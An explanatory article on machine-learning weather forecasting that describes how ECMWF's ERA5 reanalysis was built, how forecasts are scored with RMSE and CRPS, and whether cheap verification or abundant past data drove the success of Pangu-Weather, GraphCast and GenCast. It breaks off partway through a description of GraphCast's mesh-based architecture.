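# Machine-learning weather forecasting: did cheap checking or abundant past data drive its progress?

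## How weather forecasts are made, scored and archived

Machine-learning weather forecasting uses neural networks trained on records of past weather to predict the weather. Until recently, nearly all global forecasts came from computer simulations of atmospheric physics. Between 2022 and 2024, networks such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast matched or beat the best of those simulations on most standard scores. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that had long produced the leading simulations, now runs its own neural-network system, the AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF (2026) announced new versions of both on the same day in May.

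The speed of this change has drawn weather forecasting into a broader argument about AI. Some people think AI advances fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, while others think a large, clean record of past answers matters more. Weather forecasting seems to offer both, since anyone can compare a forecast with the weather that followed, and forecasters have archived decades of weather. Separating their effects requires some knowledge of how the archive was made and how the checking works.

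### From observations to a forecast

A physics-based forecast, called numerical weather prediction, starts from the equations for how air moves, warms and cools. A computer lays a grid over the globe, assigns every point a temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, and calculates what those values will be a few minutes later. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of interest. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Abbe in 1901 and Bjerknes in 1904. ECMWF has run its own version, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), since 1979.

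The simulation needs a starting state, and much of the work goes into finding one. ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes around 60 million of them available to the IFS (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026, *From space to forecast*). Most come from about 90 satellite instruments, the rest from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. These observations still don't fully describe the state of the atmosphere. Surface observations are sparse over oceans, deserts and the poles, and satellites measure radiation, from which meteorologists have to infer the temperature and humidity of the air.

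Meteorologists fill the gaps in the observations with a forecast made a few hours earlier for the present moment. They call this forecast the first guess (or background) and correct it towards the new observations. This procedure is data assimilation, and its product, the best available estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, is the analysis. A lecture from the University of Reading (2026) lists the ingredients: the first guess, the observations, an estimate of the uncertainty of each, a forecast model, a method for combining everything, and an "observation operator", which converts model values into what the instrument would have recorded. For a satellite, the operator calculates the radiation that the satellite should have measured if the first guess were right, so that the first guess and the observation can be compared in the instrument's units.

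A case with a single number shows the principle. Suppose the first guess for the temperature at some spot is 20 °C and a thermometer there reads 22 °C. Neither is exact. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m temperature identified using GraphCast*, give the typical errors that ECMWF assumes for temperature near the ground: 1.5 °C for the first guess and 2 °C for the observation. The best estimate $x$ is the value that minimises the two misfits together, each divided by the square of its typical error:

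$$J(x)=\frac{(x-20)^2}{2\times 1.5^2}+\frac{(x-22)^2}{2\times 2^2}$$

The minimum is at 20.72 °C. This estimate is 36% of the way from the forecast to the thermometer reading. It is closer to the forecast because the forecast is more reliable under these assumptions.

For the atmosphere as a whole, ECMWF uses a method called 4D-Var, which applies the same idea to millions of numbers at once. Bonavita and Lean (2021), in *4D-Var for numerical weather prediction*, describe its aim as a path through time, as consistent as possible with the first guess and with every observation in a window of typically 6 to 12 hours. Leaving out a term that corrects for biased instruments, the quantity to minimise is

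$$J(\mathbf{x})=\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_b)^{T}\mathbf{B}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_b)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{d}^{T}\mathbf{R}^{-1}\mathbf{d}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the state of the atmosphere at the start of the window, $\mathbf{x}_b$ is the first guess, and $\mathbf{d}$ contains the differences between the observations and the readings the model predicts when run forward from $\mathbf{x}$. The matrices $\mathbf{B}$ and $\mathbf{R}$ replace the two squared errors in the thermometer example. $\mathbf{B}$ also contains the correlations between errors in different places and different quantities, so a temperature reading at one point can change the estimated wind at another.

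ECMWF starts each forecast from the analysis, and the first hours of that forecast serve as the first guess for the next analysis. Lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes, so a forecast that starts at midnight on Monday has a lead time of three days for midnight on Thursday. Forecast errors grow with lead time because the simulation amplifies small errors in the analysis.

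Two ECMWF products recur throughout the research on machine-learning forecasts. HRES is a single forecast on a grid with points about 9 km apart. ENS is an ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts for the same period, each from a slightly altered starting state. The more these forecasts diverge, the less predictable the weather is, and the more reason there is to express the forecast as probabilities. ENS ran on an 18 km grid until June 2023 and has run on the 9 km grid since. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* replaced the name HRES in May 2026 with "Ensemble Control Forecast", meaning the ensemble member that starts from the unaltered state, but most of the relevant studies predate the change and use the old name.

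### How ECMWF made ERA5

ECMWF keeps its daily analyses, but they are a flawed record for training a neural network because ECMWF upgrades the IFS about once a year. An analysis from 1995 and one from 2015 come from different software, so a difference between them may reflect the software as much as the weather. A reanalysis avoids this problem by running one fixed version of the assimilation system over decades of old observations.

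ERA5 is ECMWF's fifth such record, and most machine-learning weather models train on it. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues built it with the version of the IFS in daily use from March to November 2016, as they describe in *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (2020). The record now goes back to 1940, but the main machine-learning models train on data from 1979 onward because satellite data before 1980 are very limited.

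The system works through the past in 12-hour windows, one from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC and the next from 21:00 to 09:00. Within each window, 4D-Var finds the path that best fits the first guess and the observations, and ECMWF stores the hourly state of the atmosphere along that path. A short forecast, started from the analysis nine hours into the window, supplies the first guess for the next window. The Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* notes small systematic jumps in near-surface wind at 10:00 and 22:00, where one window joins the next. ECMWF runs the system on a grid of about 31 km and, for public use, converts the results to a regular 0.25° latitude-longitude grid with 37 levels from near the ground to the upper stratosphere.

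The physics of the IFS supplied most of the values in ERA5, working from observations made at other places and hours. A 0.25° grid has about a million points. Temperature, two components of wind, humidity and the height of each pressure surface, at 37 levels, come to roughly 190 million values for every hour, or 4.6 billion a day. Hersbach and colleagues count about 0.75 million observations a day going into the system in 1979 and about 24 million by January 2019. So even in the best-observed years ERA5 contains nearly 200 values for each observation, and for 1979 about 6,000. The ratio exaggerates the guesswork, since the air at one grid point closely resembles the air at the next. Christensen and colleagues put the effective resolution of ERA5 at about 250 km, far coarser than its grid.

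The balance between physics and measurement in ERA5 varies by quantity. Rainfall is an extreme case because its totals come from the short forecasts that link the windows, so for most of the world they are the IFS's predictions from a well-observed starting state. Temperature two metres above the ground comes from a separate, simpler scheme, which corrects the first guess at each grid point with up to 50 nearby station reports. The result is still an average over a grid box, and in mountains it can differ a lot from what any one thermometer in the box records. The scheme rejects any station report that differs from the first guess by more than 7.5 °C. This usually removes faulty readings, but Christensen and colleagues traced one recurring error in ERA5 to station reports over Ethiopia that passed the check.

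The blending is useful because it gives ERA5 a value for every point and hour, in fields that roughly obey the laws of physics, which no set of raw readings would provide. But it also means that a network trained on ERA5 learns from seventy years of work on physics-based forecasting as well as from the weather, because ECMWF used that work to make the training data.

Public money paid for most of the ERA5 archive. Hersbach and colleagues count 94.6 billion observations that 4D-Var used for the years 1979 to 2019, from over 200 satellite instruments or types of conventional data. Space agencies in Europe, the United States, Japan, China and India built and flew the satellites, and some of them reprocessed old data to improve it. The European Union funded the production of ERA5 through its Copernicus Climate Change Service. ECMWF's supercomputer processed six to nine days of past weather per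 day of running, so 70 years in a single sequence would have taken between eight and twelve years. ECMWF therefore split the period into parallel streams, which overlapped so that each could stabilise before its output was used. Late in production, the team found that the system was putting summer sea ice on parts of the Baltic, and it ran eleven repair jobs to replace the affected periods. The archive from 1979 onwards fills about 5 petabytes.

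Each generation of reanalysis has also improved on the last. Forecasts that start from ERA5 stay useful for up to a day longer than those that start from its predecessor, ERA-Interim, and ECMWF (2025) lists a successor, ERA6, with a 14 km grid. Companies can download the current edition for free to train weather models.

### How forecasters score a forecast

Forecasting centres routinely compare their forecasts with what happened, which meteorologists call "forecast verification". AI researchers use a similar word, "verifiability", for how easily and reliably anyone can tell a right answer to a task from a wrong one. Weather forecasting is an odd case by that standard. The check is objective and takes fairly little effort, but for a ten-day forecast it has to wait ten days, whereas a computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds.

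Scoring a forecast also requires choosing a record of what happened. Station readings are the relevant record for anyone deciding whether to carry a coat, but Ben Bouallègue and colleagues list their drawbacks: stations are unevenly spread, their records have gaps, and a thermometer in a valley may not represent the surrounding 28 km. For global scores, meteorologists therefore mostly compare a forecast with an analysis, or with a reanalysis such as ERA5, which has a value at every grid point.

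The usual score for a single forecast is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. With $f_i$ the forecast at grid point $i$, $v_i$ the value that turned out to be right, and $w_i$ a weight,

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-v_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}}$$

The errors are weighted because boxes on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. A box at 60° north covers half the area of one at the equator, so it gets half the weight. If a temperature forecast is off by 1, 0 and 3 °C at three equally weighted points, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 9, their mean is 3.33, and the RMSE is 1.83 °C. The plain average error would be 1.33 °C. Because of the squaring, the 3 °C error accounts for nine-tenths of the sum, which affects what a network learns when it is trained to lower the RMSE.

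An ensemble needs a different score, because it gives a spread of possible values and a forecaster wants to know whether the spread was honest as well as whether the middle was close. The standard choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. ECMWF's *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, a technical memo of December 2025, gives its definition. For an ensemble of $M$ members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an outcome $y$, it equals

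$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{|x_1-y|+\dots+|x_M-y|}{M}-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<k}|x_i-x_k|$$

The first term is the average distance of the members from the outcome. The second adds up the distance between the two members of every pair and divides the total by $M^2$, and subtracting it gives credit for spread. Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 °C and the temperature is 21 °C. Their errors are 3, 1 and 1 °C, which average 1.67 °C. The second term is 0.89 °C, so the CRPS is 0.78 °C. A single forecast of 20 °C, the ensemble's average, has no spread, so its CRPS equals its error of 1 °C, which is worse than the ensemble's score.

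It might look as if a forecaster could cheat by spreading the members very wide. That fails. Members at 10, 20 and 30 °C would have an average miss of 7 and a credit of only 4.44, for a much worse score of 2.56. In expectation, nothing beats forecasting the true probabilities, and statisticians call a score with this property "proper". An equivalent formula makes the reason easier to see:

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

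$F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a temperature of $z$ or less, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed temperature. The score adds up the squared difference between the two over all temperatures. Probability placed far from the observed temperature raises the score more than probability placed near it, because it widens the difference over a larger range of temperatures.

An RMSE of 1.83 °C is hard to interpret on its own because some seasons and regions are harder to forecast than others. Researchers therefore compare a model's scores with those of ECMWF's forecasts. Google Research's *WeatherBench 2*, a public comparison of weather models, shows the RMSE of single forecasts relative to HRES and the CRPS of ensembles relative to ENS. A claim to "beat" physics-based forecasting usually means a lower RMSE than HRES, or a lower CRPS than ENS, across most of a list of variables,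 heights and lead times. These lists very often include the temperature at the level where air pressure is 850 hectopascals, about 1.5 km up, and the height of the 500-hectopascal level, about 5.5 km up, which shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows.

### The hindcast and the double use of ERA5

A hindcast is a forecast for a past date, made using only what was known before it. Hindcasts let developers test a model without waiting ten days for each result. If they start a model from the state of the atmosphere on 1 March 2018, they can score its ten-day forecast at once, because the weather of 11 March 2018 is already on file. Meteorologists did this long before they used neural networks. ECMWF runs hindcasts from ERA5 with the 2016 version of the IFS to tell real progress in its current forecasts from a run of years that were easier to forecast. In practice, hindcasts don't always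 follow the rule about prior knowledge strictly. The ERA5 field for midnight belongs to the assimilation window that ends at 09:00, so a hindcast that starts from it benefits from up to nine hours of later observations.

During development, hindcasts let researchers check a forecasting model quickly, without waiting for new weather, but only because the archive already contains a record of the outcome.

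The dependence goes further with machine-learning models. Their developers train them on ERA5 up to some year and then score them on hindcasts for later years. Christensen and colleagues describe ERA5 as both "training and verification data" for such models, and WeatherBench 2 distributes it for both uses. Most of the machine-learning forecasts that WeatherBench 2 lists also start from ERA5. When these forecasts are scored against ERA5, the training examples, starting states and right answers all come from one assimilation system, which runs a single version of the IFS, from 2016. In one exception, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started Pangu-Weather from ECMWF's operational analysis and scored it against that analysis and against weather stations.

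## Two explanations of AI progress and what each predicts about weather

Developers use ERA5 both to train their models and to score them, so the models' success fits two explanations of why AI advances faster in some fields than in others. The verification account is that AI advances fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the data account is that it advances fastest where a large, clean record of past answers already exists. Most of the general arguments for either account concern other subjects, such as mathematics, computer code and image recognition, so it takes some work to apply them to weather forecasting.

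### Cheap checking

The best-known statement of the verification account is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei observes that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Other tasks are easier to do than to check: it takes a second to propose that people should eat only bison and broccoli, and years to find out whether the diet does them any good. Wei proposes "verifier's law": the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

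His reason comes from how neural networks learn. Training is a long series of small adjustments, called gradient steps, that gradually reduce the network's errors. A quick check lets developers run many steps, and an informative check makes each step more effective. Wei was thinking mainly of reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each one and shifts towards whatever scored well.

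Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, holds a similar view. He argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that programmers in the 1980s could automate work they could specify as explicit rules, such as bookkeeping. Today's developers specify an objective and let training find the program, so they can automate whatever they can verify. He says the task should be "resettable" (a new attempt can begin at any time), "efficient" (many attempts are possible) and "rewardable" (an automatic process scores each attempt). For other tasks, he thinks developers have to hope that skills carry over or use weaker methods such as imitation.

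GraphCast doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, but it fits better under the tasks that Karpathy says developers can optimise directly than under imitation. Its training does look a lot like imitation, because the network learns to reproduce the states in ERA5. But imitation is weak mainly when what is copied differs from what people want. For example, a program that copies a mediocre chess player's moves learns mediocre chess. In weather forecasting, the recorded next state is very nearly what people want.

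Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties. Weather forecasting gets different marks on them for live forecasts and for hindcasts:

| Wei's property | Live forecast | Hindcast |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: everyone agrees what a good answer is | Mostly | Mostly |
| Fast: a check takes a few seconds | No | Yes |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Partly | Yes |
| Low-noise: the check closely tracks the quality of the answer | Mostly | Mostly |
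| Continuous: answers can be better or worse by degrees | Yes | Yes |

Live forecasts fall far short of the speed criterion, since checking a ten-day forecast takes ten days, or 864,000 seconds. They only partly meet the scalability criterion. Forecasters can score a hundred rival models against today's weather, each at a million grid points, but there is only one atmosphere, and it provides only four six-hourly states a day. With hindcasts, developers can start forecasts from thousands of past dates in parallel, and GraphCast produces each ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

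Objectivity is rated "mostly" because forecasters agree that a forecast should match the weather but have to choose which record of the weather to compare it with. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) scored their network against ERA5 but scored ECMWF's HRES against the states from which HRES starts. This was reasonable because HRES would show an error against ERA5 before its forecast had begun, but it meant that the two systems were scored against different records. The team also left rainfall out of the comparison because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases.

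The noise is easiest to see in Ethiopia. Christensen and colleagues found that at 06:00 UTC on about 7% of dates in 2014–2016, ERA5 has a large patch of the Ethiopian Highlands too warm, by as much as 5 °C. GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for those mornings didn't contain this error, so scoring them against ERA5 would have counted correct forecasts as wrong. Chance adds another kind of noise. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been good, and it would take a long run of such days to tell. Both problems also affect the scoring of live forecasts. ECMWF's operational analysis contains the same Ethiopian error.

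Hindcasts do well on Wei's list, while live forecasts do badly on speed of verification. Since developers train and test on past weather, verifier's law predicts rapid progress, which occurred. But hindcasts do better than live forecasts only because there is an archive of past weather.

### A large record of past answers

The physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued for the data account in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay on the website Edge. He took six famous AI breakthroughs from 1994 to 2015 and compared how old the main algorithm and dataset were at the time of each. When Google's GoogLeNet came close to human performance at recognising objects in 2014, its type of network was 25 years old, while ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs it used, had been available for four years. On average, the algorithms were about 18 years old and the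 datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suspects that the right algorithm often sits in the literature until somebody builds a dataset for it.

This is thin evidence. A list of six well-publicised breakthroughs leaves out datasets that existed for decades without leading to one. Researchers also constantly publish new datasets and like to use them, so most breakthroughs would use a recent dataset even if data weren't the constraint. At least one of the breakthroughs that Wissner-Gross credits to data, DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2015, is an equally good example for the verification account. Its "dataset" was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of over fifty video games. The environment is software that runs a game and returns a score, not a record of past answers, so it meets all three of Karpathy's conditions.

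Weather scientists credit past data with part of the progress. Christensen and colleagues write that the availability of ERA5 "arguably" made the machine-learning revolution in forecasting possible, and they mention its coverage, range of variables and open licence. In December 2025 the US weather agency, NOAA, introduced its own AI models. In CBS News's *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*, Daryl Kleist, deputy director of the agency's Environmental Modeling Center, said that much of the gain in skill came from training on analysis data. Older physics-based systems had produced much of that data. In ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution*, Umberto Modigliani, the organisation's acting director of forecasts and services, credits decades of trusted data and shared infrastructure as well as better algorithms.

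ECMWF also refines the data explanation by attributing ERA5's quality as a record to its length, global completeness, documentation, and the physical consistency between its variables. It warns that a large volume of data isn't enough, because developers also need tools to find, transform and move petabytes of it.

All of these people know the models well, but most are praising their own institutions' work. ECMWF makes ERA5 and is now producing its successor, half of the Ethiopian study's authors work at ECMWF, and Kleist's centre develops physics-based models. None of them tried to separate the effect of the data from the effect of easy checking. Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had no archive to promote, made a related argument. They said that physics-based forecasts become more accurate with more computing power, but not with more historical data. Experts have to study the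 past and then write better equations or approximations by hand, while a neural network can learn from the archive directly. If that is right, networks overtook physics-based models partly because they could learn from data that had been accumulating for decades.

At least one weather researcher gave part of the credit to checking. When Stephan Rasp introduced *WeatherBench*, the forerunner of WeatherBench 2, he complained that three early studies of neural-network forecasting were very hard to compare because they had used different data and scores. He therefore packaged ERA5 in a convenient form with a common set of scores, hoping to do for weather what the image collections MNIST and ImageNet had done for deep learning in general. Because WeatherBench supplied both data and a test, it's hard to classify it as one or the other. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine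 Learning*, argues more generally that researchers use datasets to define their problems as well as to train models.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, doesn't choose between data and checking. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis 2024), he listed three features of a problem that suits AI: an enormous space of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise, and "lots of data and/or an accurate and efficient simulator". GraphCast was among his examples of AI for science. In a later interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika 2026), he repeated the criteria, added that he would ideally have both data and a simulator, and named weather systems among the problems with the right characteristics. Weather has both, since ECMWF used its simulator to make the ERA5 dataset.

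The criterion about an enormous space of solutions fits GraphCast less well. DeepMind's Go program searched many possible moves for the best one, while GraphCast computes a single next state without searching. Nobody could score a set of candidate forecasts anyway, because nobody knows tomorrow's weather yet. The objective guides GraphCast only during training, when the weather it is predicting has already been recorded.

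If a problem needs both an objective and data, asking which drove progress amounts to asking which was missing before. Protein structure, Hassabis's main example, shows why the answer can be unclear. A competition called CASP has tested structure predictions every two years since 1994, and over the decades biologists built up a public record of about 170,000 known structures. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy in 2020, so 26 years of testing clearly weren't enough on their own. But DeepMind also introduced a new network design in the last few of those years, and the history alone doesn't show how much the design and the data each contributed.

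### Thirteen trillion stored answers

GraphCast gives an idea of how much checking an archive allows. Lam and colleagues trained it on ERA5 for 1979–2017. Those 39 years have 14,245 days, which at four states a day makes 56,980 states. Each state has 721 × 1,440 grid points, and each point has 227 values: five for the surface, plus six variables at each of 37 heights. The total is

$$56{,}980\times 721\times 1{,}440\times 227\approx 1.34\times 10^{13}$$

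or about 13 trillion numbers to check against. GraphCast takes two successive states as its input and predicts the state six hours later, and the training program compares every predicted value with the one in ERA5. Later in training, GraphCast continues from its own output for up to twelve steps, or three days, and the program compares the result at every step. A single stored state can thus check forecasts that began at twelve different times.

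The training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. Collecting the same answers live would have taken 39 years, and a developer who saved them each day would also have ended up with an archive. At four bytes each, 13 trillion numbers take up about 54 terabytes. ECMWF offers a much coarser version for training, with points about 1° apart. It covers 1979 to 2023 in half a terabyte, according to ECMWF's *ERA5 training data*, and would fit on an ordinary external drive.

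The figure of 13 trillion overstates the number of independent checks, because the temperature at one grid point is a very good guide to the temperature at the next. Christensen and colleagues' figure of about 250 km for ERA5's effective resolution allows a crude correction. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, enough for some 8,000 squares with sides of 250 km. Replacing the million grid points with 8,000 squares reduces 13 trillion to around 100 billion. Neighbouring heights and successive six-hourly states also resemble each other, which would reduce the number a good deal further. For anything that depends on the season, the archive contains only 39 winters.

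Past weather can be used to check forecasts because the weather doesn't react to them. If two models disagree about the temperature in Paris on 11 March 2018, the recorded temperature can be used to score both of them and any other model. By contrast, a large record of what people ate and how their health developed would reveal little about Wei's bison diet if nobody in the record had tried it. Many tasks that interest AI developers resemble the diet, since the outcome depends on what the system does, and a log contains outcomes only for what somebody did.

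ERA5 also gives a network far more to learn from than a pass-or-fail result would. Suppose a forecast is 3 °C too warm over Paris and exactly right everywhere else. It would fail a test that requires every point to be within 2 °C. If that failure were the only feedback, the network would get one bit of information, with no indication of the error's location, variable or direction.

Now suppose the training program has the full field of right answers. Leaving out the weights for area, height and variable, the error over $n$ values, and its slope with respect to any one of them, are

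$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-v_i)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}=\frac{2}{n}\,(f_i-v_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast value and $v_i$ the recorded one. The slope is zero everywhere except Paris, where it is positive, which means that a lower value there would reduce the error. GraphCast has about 236 million such slopes for every predicted state. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, traces them back through the network to work out how to change each of its 36.7 million adjustable parameters. One comparison is enough to give every parameter a direction.

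Reinforcement learning has to manage without this. In its simplest form, the system makes a forecast $f$, receives a reward $R$, and changes its parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(f)$$

Here $p_\theta(f)$ is the probability that the system produces that forecast, and $b$ is a typical reward. The whole forecast becomes more likely if its reward is above $b$ and less likely if it is below, even when some parts were right and others wrong. It takes many attempts for training to reinforce the good parts and not the bad ones. Karpathy thinks verifiability is the best predictor of progress, but he calls reinforcement learning "terrible", according to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a reader's summary of a podcast interview.

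Making the reward continuous, as Wei's fifth property requires, has limited benefit. An overall error of 1.83 °C carries more information than "fail", but it is still one number for the whole globe. GraphCast benefits from having the answers themselves. Anyone who has the right answer can check a proposed one by comparing the two, but a check doesn't generally reveal the answer. For example, a program can confirm that a sudoku is wrong without holding the solution. Because ERA5 supplies the answers, it provides everything a verifier would and much more.

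### Whether an archive counts as a check

Wei has a good reply available. He points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand. A competition maths problem may be hard to mark from scratch, but it's trivial with an answer key. Coding sites prepare test cases so that they needn't read each solution. ERA5 looks like an answer key for the weather. ECMWF did the hard work of making it, and developers can now check a forecast against it with very little effort. On this view, the archive mattered because it made forecasts quick to verify, so verifier's law still holds. Wei's remark that each training step should carry "a lot of signal" even accounts for the advantage of a full field of errors, although none of his five properties measures how much information a check provides.

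The reply is fair, but it removes much of the law's content. If every record of past answers counts as an answer key, then any task with a large record is easy to verify, and the data account becomes part of verifier's law. Text on the web records which word came next, so predicting the next word would be about as verifiable as predicting the next state of the atmosphere. Yet Karpathy counts creative work among the areas where AI lags. He could answer that writing a good novel is a different task from predicting the next word and has no answer key. That seems right, but it means the law's implications depend on how one describes the task.

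Wei's condition that a task must be possible to solve also makes the law harder to disprove. Anyone can quickly check the prime factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. A defender of the law can always suggest that none exists.

Even on the widest reading, the law still implies slow progress in some cases, such as when answers arrive late and nobody has a usable record, or when the outcome depends on an action nobody has tried, as with the diet. But on this reading its predictions about weather can't differ from those of the data account, because any archive that helps would count in favour of both.

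The data account is just as easy to stretch, because "data" can be defined broadly. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis described how AlphaGo mastered Go by playing against itself and learning from its mistakes. This should count against the view that progress needs a record of past answers, unless those games are data. Wissner-Gross would presumably say they are, since he treated a set of Atari games as a dataset.

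The two accounts disagree once each keeps to its narrower claim. Wei's five properties concern how well developers can check any given answer, not how many different past cases they have. A team with one year of ERA5 can check forecasts for that year just as objectively and quickly as a team with 39 years can. For some problems, being able to check answers this well would be enough. Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, tests them and refines the best. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones, and the solution doesn't have to be useful for anything else. Wei contrasts this with traditional machine learning, where developers already have the answers to the training problems and want to know how the network will do on new ones.

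Weather forecasting belongs with traditional machine learning. A forecast for 11 March 2018 is now useful only as training for predicting future weather. A network trained on a single year might memorise that year's storms and do badly on the next. This is a reason to favour the data explanation even before looking at any experiments. However, checking also helps researchers choose between designs. They can hold some years back from training and compare dozens of networks on them within days. Without such tests, they would be slow to find out which networks forecast new weather well, however much data they had.

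### Four ways to separate the accounts

GraphCast's good scores on past years fit both explanations, because every hindcast has recorded weather that it can be quickly checked against. To separate the explanations, researchers have to change either the amount of past data or the speed of checking, and keep everything else as constant as they can.

Shortening the training history is the cleanest change because it leaves the score and the speed of checking as they were. Replacing the ERA5 labels with raw instrument readings gives a result that is harder to interpret. *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes a version of AIFS that ECMWF built this way. Raw readings have gaps and contain none of the physics that went into ERA5, but they are also noisier, which is a disadvantage on Wei's list too. A small loss of accuracy would therefore prove little. Since decades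 of raw readings are themselves a large record, a success would count only against the version of the data explanation that requires a clean record.

Researchers can also change the score used in training and keep the archive the same. Any network gets better at what its developers train it to do, so the size of the effect is the useful result. The delay between a forecast and its outcome is the hardest factor to isolate, because hindcasts cover past weather whose outcomes are already known. Delay matters for live forecasts, and for forecasts of events so far ahead or so rare that the archive holds few comparable cases. When outcomes arrive late and the archive is short, both explanations predict slow progress, so such cases can't help researchers choose between them.

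| Change | Verification account | Data account |
|---|---|---|
| Less history | Little loss, if enough past weather remains for quick tests | Accuracy falls, especially for rare weather |
| Raw readings replace ERA5 as labels | Little loss beyond the effect of extra noise | Large loss, because the record is patchier and lacks ERA5's physics |
| A different score, same data | Large effect: models improve at whatever the new score measures | Small effect: the archive sets the limit |
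| The answer comes late | Progress slows as the wait grows | Little slowdown while the archive holds enough similar cases |

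## How Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast learn, and how they scored on past years

The good scores of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast fit both the verification account and the data account. But the models' training procedures make clear what the archive supplied and what the checking did.

All three models work by repetition. The network takes the present state of the atmosphere and produces the state some hours later. It then takes that output as its new input, and continues in this way to day seven, ten or fifteen. The models differ in the details:

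| | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | GenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One state | Two states, 6 hours apart | Two states, 12 hours apart, and random noise |
| Values predicted at each grid point | 69 | 227 | 84 |
| Time step | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Training years | 1979–2017 | 1979–2017 | 1979–2018 |
| Training error | Absolute | Squared | Squared, after removing noise |
| Training time | 16 days on 192 chips, for each of four networks | 4 weeks on 32 chips | 5 days on 32 newer chips |
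| Main test year | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 |
| Physics-based rival | IFS | HRES | ENS |

### Pangu-Weather's four networks

Huawei's team described its model in a preprint, *Pangu-Weather* (November 2022), and then in a journal article, *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, by Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023). The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer divides its input into pieces and repeatedly revises its description of each piece using the descriptions of the others. Where a language model uses bits of text, Pangu-Weather uses blocks of air four grid points wide, four long and two levels high, plus a layer of flat blocks for the surface. This makes 8 layers of 360 by 181 blocks, about 520,000 in all, each described by 192 numbers.

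Pangu-Weather compares blocks only within windows of at most 144 blocks. This takes about 75 million comparisons per round, whereas comparing every block with every other would take about 270 billion. The windows shift by half their width from one round to the next so that information can cross their borders, and they wrap around from the eastern edge of the map to the western. After 16 rounds, the network converts the blocks back into temperatures, winds, humidities and pressures on the original grid.

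Bi and colleagues adapted this design to the atmosphere by treating height as a third dimension, whereas FourCastNet, an earlier neural network, worked in two. They also added learned terms that depend on latitude and height, because the same pattern of wind or pressure can mean different things near the equator and near a pole.

Errors build up in any such model because each step starts from the output of the one before. A network with a six-hour step needs 28 steps to reach day seven. To reduce the number of steps, Bi and colleagues trained four separate networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and Pangu-Weather always uses the longest step that fits in the remaining time. A 56-hour forecast uses two steps of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1, and a seven-day forecast needs only seven steps. However, forecasts for neighbouring hours can come from very different sequences of steps, so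 the predicted weather may jump between them. For example, the forecast for hour 23 takes six steps (three of 6 hours, one of 3 and two of 1), while the forecast for hour 24 takes one.

During training, the program compares each predicted state with the ERA5 state for the same hour and averages the absolute errors, with a different weight for each variable. Each network went through the 341,880 hourly states in the 39 training years 100 times, which makes about 34 million comparisons of whole states per network. Bi and colleagues think longer training would have improved the forecasts further. Training all four networks took about 12,300 chip-days, or 34 years on a single chip. Once trained, Pangu-Weather produces a 24-hour forecast in 1.4 seconds.

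### GraphCast's mesh

GraphCast does most of its calculation on a mesh of triangles. The points of a latitude–longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so a network working directly on the grid would do far too much of its computing there. To build the mesh, Lam and colleagues start with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and split every triangle into four, six times over. The resulting mesh has 40,962 points, spaced almost evenly over the globe, about 120 km apart.

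GraphCast has three parts. The encoder collects data from the grid points around each mesh point. The processor then revises the values at every mesh point 16 times, each time using the values at the points connected to it. The decoder maps the result back onto the grid.

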